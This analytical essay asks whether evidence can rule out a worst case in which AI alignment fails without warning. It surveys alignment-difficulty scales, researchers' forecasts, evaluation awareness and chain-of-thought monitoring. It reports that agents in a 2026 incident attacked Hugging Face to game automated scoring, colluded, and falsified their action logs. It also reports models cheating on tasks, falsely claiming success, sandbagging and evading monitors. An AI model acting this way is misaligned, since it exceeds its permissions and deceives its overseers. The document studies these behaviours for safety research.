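Anthropic divided the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, methods that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. They include reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, in which an AI does much of the rating according to written principles. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

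Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, drew the difficulty of AI alignment as a probability distribution. The axis runs from trivial to impossible, with steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP in between. Safety research raises the chance of a good outcome by dealing with progressively harder cases, starting with the easiest.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) is more detailed. It defines each level by the method that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change the world.

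| Level | What would be enough | What the problem is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training | Even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Careful RLHF | Models need guidance in unusual situations |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human ratings cover too few situations |
| 4–5 | AI that helps people supervise, and then AI that researches better supervision | Models learn to deceive human raters, but better supervision can stop this |
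| 6 | Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings | Deception survives even perfect feedback on behaviour |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Models learn to evade the inspection tools too |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Problems emerge too fast to study, or only after release |
| 9 | An alternative to deep learning, the basis of today's AI | Nobody can align deep learning systems, however much they change them |
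| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

The numbers show only the order of the levels, and Martin suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. From level 8 on, he assumes a "sharp left turn", an idea from Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares in which a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier alignment methods stop working. The level can also rise as AI improves. In 2023 Martin placed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, between levels 2 and 3, but thought its successor might need level 5.

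In a comment on Martin's post, the researcher John Wentworth disputed even the order. He argued that Constitutional AI would work only in the very easiest worlds, and that simply prompting a model would work in some worlds too hard for RLHF. He reasoned that human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the rater, including deception. Martin agreed that RLHF is worse than prompting if deception arises by default, but thought RLHF was better in easy worlds.

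Another commenter, Joseph Bloom, doubted that it was useful to describe reality in terms of which solutions would work before anyone had observed the systems in question. Martin conceded that the scale was better for orientation than for science, but thought it might reflect a real variable, such as how much pressure a system would need beyond feedback on its behaviour.

A tail defined as "everything above level 7" would be subject to the same disputes. It would also emphasize the wrong thing, because the hardest level is not necessarily the most dangerous. If everyone knew that alignment was impossible, the right policy would be clear, though perhaps difficult to enforce. A very hard problem that looks easy is more dangerous. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concluded that developers should assume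 they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't.

### A testable worst case

In the worst case, alignment methods that appear to work on systems people can observe fail without warning on more capable ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same situation in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them or to resist being aligned. The alignment must still hold once the AI has that power, in conditions where nobody could have tested it thoroughly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that many alignment problems don't appear in weaker, safer systems, so developers may have to solve them on the first attempt that matters.

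The company Mechanize calls the case for doom unfalsifiable in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. This is a fair objection to a claim that concerns only future systems and names no level of capability, since its supporters can always say that the dangerous systems haven't arrived yet.

A testable version of the worst-case claim has to name the training method, the level of capability, and what would count as a failure and as a warning. Suppose developers train models that can do a week of a researcher's work, and careful audits find no sign of deception. The claim could then be that the same method, applied to models that can do a year of that work, produces one that hides its goals and that its developers can no longer correct. This claim would be wrong if the more capable models turned out to be honest. It would also be wrong if models in between showed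 the same deception early enough for people to fix it, although alignment might still be very hard in that case.

A scenario from Mateusz Bagiński, who also commented on Martin's post, shows why the timing of the warning matters. In it, alignment methods work well far beyond human level until about 2100, when it gradually becomes clear that AI systems are no longer doing what people want. By then, the economy depends on them too heavily for people to switch them off. Bagiński placed this at level 8 or higher, although it involves neither deception nor a sudden leap in ability. Martin thought such a failure could happen at level 2, because people would have a chance to notice the problem. Under the definition used here, it belongs to the worst case if the signs come too late to act on.

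MIRI expects some early warning signs. The first models that try to deceive their evaluators are bad at it, and MIRI worries that some observers therefore conclude that the behaviour is harmless. A misread warning may be no more useful than no warning, but the observers would then be partly at fault.

### Who expects it

Yudkowsky and Soares think something close to the worst case will happen if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Their main reason is that training selects for behaviour but leaves the goals behind it unknown. MIRI compares this with human evolution, which favoured a taste for sweet and fatty food because it once led people to eat well. The taste remained after people invented junk food, but it no longer led them to eat well. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that, in the same way, a model that seems friendly in situations like its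 training will probably not stay friendly once it can invent technology and create new options for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares are not at level 10, however. MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle, but doesn't think anyone will find them soon.

The evolutionary comparison gives a reason training could go wrong, but doesn't show that it almost certainly will. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that AI could plausibly take over but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty that it will.

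Several researchers at the AI companies consider the worst case a serious possibility, though not the default. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, writes that most current models are pretty well aligned. But people can still read and understand what these models do, so he thinks alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program, and perhaps close to as hard as P versus NP.

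Hubinger worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. A model has to gather money and influence to do such tasks well, so the training rewards it for doing so. Enough of this training could produce a system that consistently pursues long-term goals. If they aren't the goals its developers intended, the system can best protect them by behaving well until the developers release it. Since training rewards only results, and the results look good, nothing then pushes the goals back towards what the developers wanted. Hubinger says developers haven't yet done much training of this kind. He has lowered his probability of a catastrophe from a model that became misaligned just by learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

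Leike is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been, because simple changes to training removed much of the bad behaviour that had worried him in early 2025. He still calls aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem, and he plans to leave it to an AI researcher as capable as people. One of his readers pointed out a risk in this plan. Human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, but many copies of one model may all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement would add little evidence that they were right.

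At OpenAI, Boaz Barak takes a similar view. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he says that models become better aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argued that safety will come from many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea, and that there will be no single moment when AI reaches human level. An OpenAI essay from September 2026 calls for "extreme caution" and says the company will hold back further scaling if necessary.

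Adrià Garriga-Alonso expects current methods to be enough to align AI. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that pretraining on human text gives models a good grasp of human values, and that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build and progress has been smooth.

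Some people in this debate have given probabilities, but for different events. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, Dalrymple directs a programme at a British research funding agency, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Human extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | upward of 90% |
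| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, early 2024 | Training on long real-world tasks leads to catastrophe | 20–25% |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, with international coordination and heavy investment in safety | 7% |
| David Dalrymple, January 2026 | AI causes human extinction, even with no further progress on alignment | 5–8%, down from 40–50% |

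None of these figures is the probability of the worst case. Amodei's figure doesn't specify a cause, and Greenblatt's assumes a much greater effort than the world is making. An easy problem can also end in disaster if nobody does the work. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

The main disagreement about the worst case is whether people will see failures while they can still correct them. Garriga-Alonso and Leike both expect progress to be gradual enough for developers to adjust their methods as they go. But even gradual progress would eventually produce models whose work people can't understand. Leike compares training such models to trying to raise a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust.

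## Could evidence exclude the worst case of alignment first?

Kelly and Tan's planner could reject an ECS of 6°C within years because so sensitive a planet would warm faster than a moderate one even in ordinary years. Observation excludes an extreme hypothesis quickly only if that hypothesis predicts something different from the milder ones. The worst case of AI alignment, a failure without warning on more capable systems, predicts that today's systems will mostly look fine, which is also what one would expect if alignment were easy. (Kelly and Tan wrote about climate, and extending their argument to AI is an inference.)

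### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an observer gives the worst case a probability of 10%. Developers test a model for deception and hidden goals and find nothing. If such a clean result has a probability of 0.5 in the worst case and 0.99 otherwise, five independent clean results lower the probability of the worst case to

0.1 × 0.5⁵ / (0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9 × 0.99⁵) ≈ 0.4%.

The table repeats the calculation for less informative tests. All the probabilities are illustrative.

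| Chance of a clean result in the worst case | Chance otherwise | Number of clean results | Probability of the worst case afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 36 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | any number | 10% |

A test that would expose the worst case only one time in ten needs 36 clean results to provide as much evidence against it as five from a more sensitive test. If clean results are equally likely whether or not the worst case is true, they provide no evidence about it.

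The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 30% chance that a worst-case system passes every test. It might recognize them all, the tests might all miss the same flaw, or the problem might arise only in later models. If other systems always pass, the probability of the worst case never falls below 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, however many tests of this kind are run. An observer who treated ten tests as independent, each with a 50% chance that a worst-case system passes, would report 0.01%. Excluding the worst case with 99% confidence would require the chance of passing every test to be below about 9%.

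In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, discuss plans to let AI systems do much of the research on alignment. They point out that nobody can safely give a powerful system the opportunity to cause serious harm to see whether it would. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model, and then judge what these imply. A central concern of the paper is that those judgements may all be wrong in the same way, because studies share assumptions and methods, researchers share biases, and AI research assistants share training data. An overall safety assessment could then be badly wrong even if every study in it is correct.

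Researchers can estimate how often a bad system would pass the tests by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the tests catch it. This method resembles the perfect-model experiments of climate science. Its estimates are optimistic for the same reason, since the model misbehaves in a way that its makers thought of.

### Models that recognize a test

A model sometimes recognizes that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a misaligned model gives itself away in half of the tests it doesn't recognize, but recognizes 80% of all tests and behaves well in those. Its chance of a clean result on each test is then 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it recognized none. After five clean results, the probability of the worst case is 6% instead of 0.4%.

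Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports elevated evaluation awareness, though less than in some other recent models. To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic used real computing environments and its own code, and drew on real sessions that offered good opportunities to undermine the company's safety work. Anthropic thinks evaluation awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

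Evaluation awareness makes clean results less informative, by an amount that depends on how often a misaligned model would recognize a test and change its behaviour. It doesn't itself help an observer tell whether a model is misaligned, because an honest model can also notice that a situation looks artificial.

Monitoring real use partly avoids this problem. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and a few times tried to access a service illegitimately. Such attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic says they were all aimed at completing the user's task. This is good evidence that the model does not pursue its own goals at every opportunity, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that it would wait until it had a real chance of success.

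*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's assessment of this earlier model is in places more reassuring than the evidence justifies, because the model may have recognized tests, the behavioural measures may not capture what they are meant to, and the AI models that judged the results were very similar. The similarity of the judges is a concrete case of a shared blind spot. The post does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

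### Models that can hide their reasoning

Developers can avoid having to determine a model's goals by showing that it couldn't hide misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the chain of thought, and developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour. If a model can't keep a harmful plan out of this text, finding no such plan there is strong evidence that it doesn't have one.

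This kind of evidence has weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

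Most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. But OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decline in monitorability, the extent to which the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour, according to Astra's system card (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

The tests in which Astra is told to evade its monitors measure something close to what the example needs, the chance that a badly aligned model would look well aligned. They don't show that Astra is badly aligned, because any sufficiently capable model might succeed at hiding when told to, whether or not it would hide on its own.

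OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them. Forty flags for Astra could then mean 50 cases at the same detection rate, or 100 cases at half the rate. The first explanation seems more likely, because nothing OpenAI reports suggests that detection fell by half in ordinary work. Better monitoring would let us choose between the two explanations with more confidence.

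The decline may continue. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

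Anthropic has already lost another kind of evidence. It used to give its models research tasks to rule out the ability to speed up AI development dramatically, because a model that failed them almost certainly lacked that ability. Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer counts the results as evidence that a model is below the danger level. Kelly and Tan's planner learned faster as the planet warmed. Misbehaviour may likewise become more visible as AI systems become more capable, but the systems may also get better at concealing it.

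### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at OpenAI on behalf of Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

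Many of the agents couldn't complete their tasks in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could trick it. Some also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always in small trials that were easy to spot, though they couldn't rule out more skilful cases.

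This is strong evidence against the easiest scenarios, in which AI systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Its implications for the worst case are less clear. Suppose an observer initially assigns a 45% probability to alignment being easy, 45% to its being hard but with visible failures that people can fix, and 10% to the worst case. Suppose also that an incident like this has a 10% chance of happening if alignment is easy and 60% if it is hard but fixable.

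| | Before the incident | Afterwards, if its chance was 30% in the worst case | Afterwards, if its chance was 60% in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45% | 13% | 12% |
| Hard but fixable | 45% | 78% | 72% |
| Worst case | 10% | 9% | 16% |

After a visible failure, an observer should largely give up the idea that alignment is easy. But the probability of the worst case could go up or down, depending on whether the observer expects dangerous systems to reveal themselves early. The same failure can make alignment look harder and a failure without warning look slightly less likely.

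Several details favour the hard but fixable case. The agents wrote out their plans in text that people could read, and in the cases the investigators saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than humans. Milder versions of the behaviour were already known. In May, Bowkis and colleagues cited developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. So developers had some warning that agents given impossible tasks would cheat, though not that they would do it together and on this scale.

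Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case had involved a single agent altering a test or looking up answers. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The July agents made little effort to deceive people, but she thinks they could easily have done so, and later ones may cover their tracks better. She is therefore not sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

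If she is right, the incident is poor evidence against the worst case. A warning counts against the worst case only if people can use it to prevent later failures, and the next failure may look quite different from this one.

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover some of the most informative questions: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the planned fixes address its causes. If developers can trace the behaviour to a training run and remove it, that favours the fixable case. If it appeared abruptly in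 a more capable model, with nothing in the training to explain it, that would fit the worst case better.

The three investigators had six days, far too little time to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

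### Better test scores and a higher risk rating

In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low", but it rated Claude Opus 5.5, released two months later, one step worse, as "low". Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Opus 5.5 is also much less likely than other recent models to exceed its authority or take actions that are hard to reverse.

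The rating had changed before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that it had become more uncertain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the new rating. The change therefore reflects what Anthropic learned from incidents rather than a bad result for Opus 5.5. An observer can reasonably become less confident while test scores improve, if the incidents show that good scores were less reassuring than they had seemed.

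Anthropic has since extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. This should make a clean result more informative, because a model with the tendencies seen in July would now be more likely to fail.

Both ratings concern the harm that Anthropic's current models might do through misaligned actions, not how hard alignment is. Even in the worst case, current models could be quite safe and their successors dangerous, so a rating of "very low" would be unsurprising whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible.

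Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to arguing for excluding a worst case, though again only for current models. It claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It supports this with experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their alignment.

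Each of these four arguments alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. But experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones both depend on people being able to notice misalignment, so a form that escapes notice would weaken both. The report's limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes and, more important for the worst case, that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly with scale.

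### Failures that people can already measure

Research on fixing known problems has gone well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

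The agents' best methods beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, although the humans could not revise their ideas after a trial. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These results count against the view that every alignment problem needs a rare human insight, at least for problems people can measure. They help much less in distinguishing the worst case from less severe ones. An agent can improve a score only if a test produces one, and Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach. They add that some harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. They also did not check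 whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, where Hubinger expects the most dangerous goals to develop.

The tests on larger models are more relevant, because in the worst case methods stop working as capability grows. So far the methods have kept working, but the models in the main experiments were all much weaker than the best available, and Opus 4.8 was only slightly ahead of the model that trained it. Repeating the experiment with a wide gap in capability between the two models would test the worst case much better, if people could still tell whether it had succeeded.

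That condition may be hard to meet. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded these attempts, but note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues also worry about honest mistakes. If developers train AI researchers to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check, so the two papers are compatible.

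### Whether present systems are informative

Those who think experiments can exclude the worst case have a good argument. People who expect the worst case usually say what would cause it, and those causes should have some effect on present models. If training on long tasks rewards models for gathering power, as Hubinger fears, researchers can give a model increasing amounts of such training and test whether it starts to gather power in other settings. If it doesn't over a wide range of training amounts, that version of the worst case becomes less likely.

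AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists, who have only one planet and can't rerun its history. AI researchers can run a model thousands of times in the same situation, change one part of its training, or examine its internal workings. They can also design experiments in which the hypotheses make different predictions, rather than wait for such a case to arise by chance.

MIRI and others reply that some of the causes are absent in weaker systems. A model that has no chance of resisting its developers gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could succeed. People may also be unable to learn from the first serious failure. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a medium called the aether carried light, and experiments eventually showed that this was wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't safely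 correct their mistakes this way, because an overconfident assessment could lead developers to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

The disagreement can be expressed as a single number, the share of the worst case that would leave no trace in present systems. The example used 30%, which leaves a probability of about 3% after any number of clean tests. If the share is 5%, the limit is about 0.6%, and tests of present systems could nearly settle the matter. If it is 90%, the limit is 9%, and the tests would barely change the probability. Clean tests can't determine this share, because they are equally likely whether the worst case is absent or present without a trace. The limit also depends on the starting probability. Someone who begins with 90% on the worst case and accepts the 30% share still gives it 73% after perfect results.

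More capable systems will provide further evidence, but it may not come soon enough. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which each generation of AI helps researchers assess the next, with only a small gap in capability between them. Suppose the observer's 10% is the probability of a failure that comes without warning and is equally likely at each of the next ten steps. The probability that the failure still lies ahead is about 5% after five safe steps and about 1% after nine. Unlike in Kelly and Tan's simulations, the probability does not fall rapidly at first, because each safe step rules out only a failure at that step.

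The steps are unlikely to be equally dangerous in practice. If most of the danger lies at the start, a few successful generations would be very reassuring. If it lies where people can no longer check a system's work, even many successes before that point would barely lower the probability.
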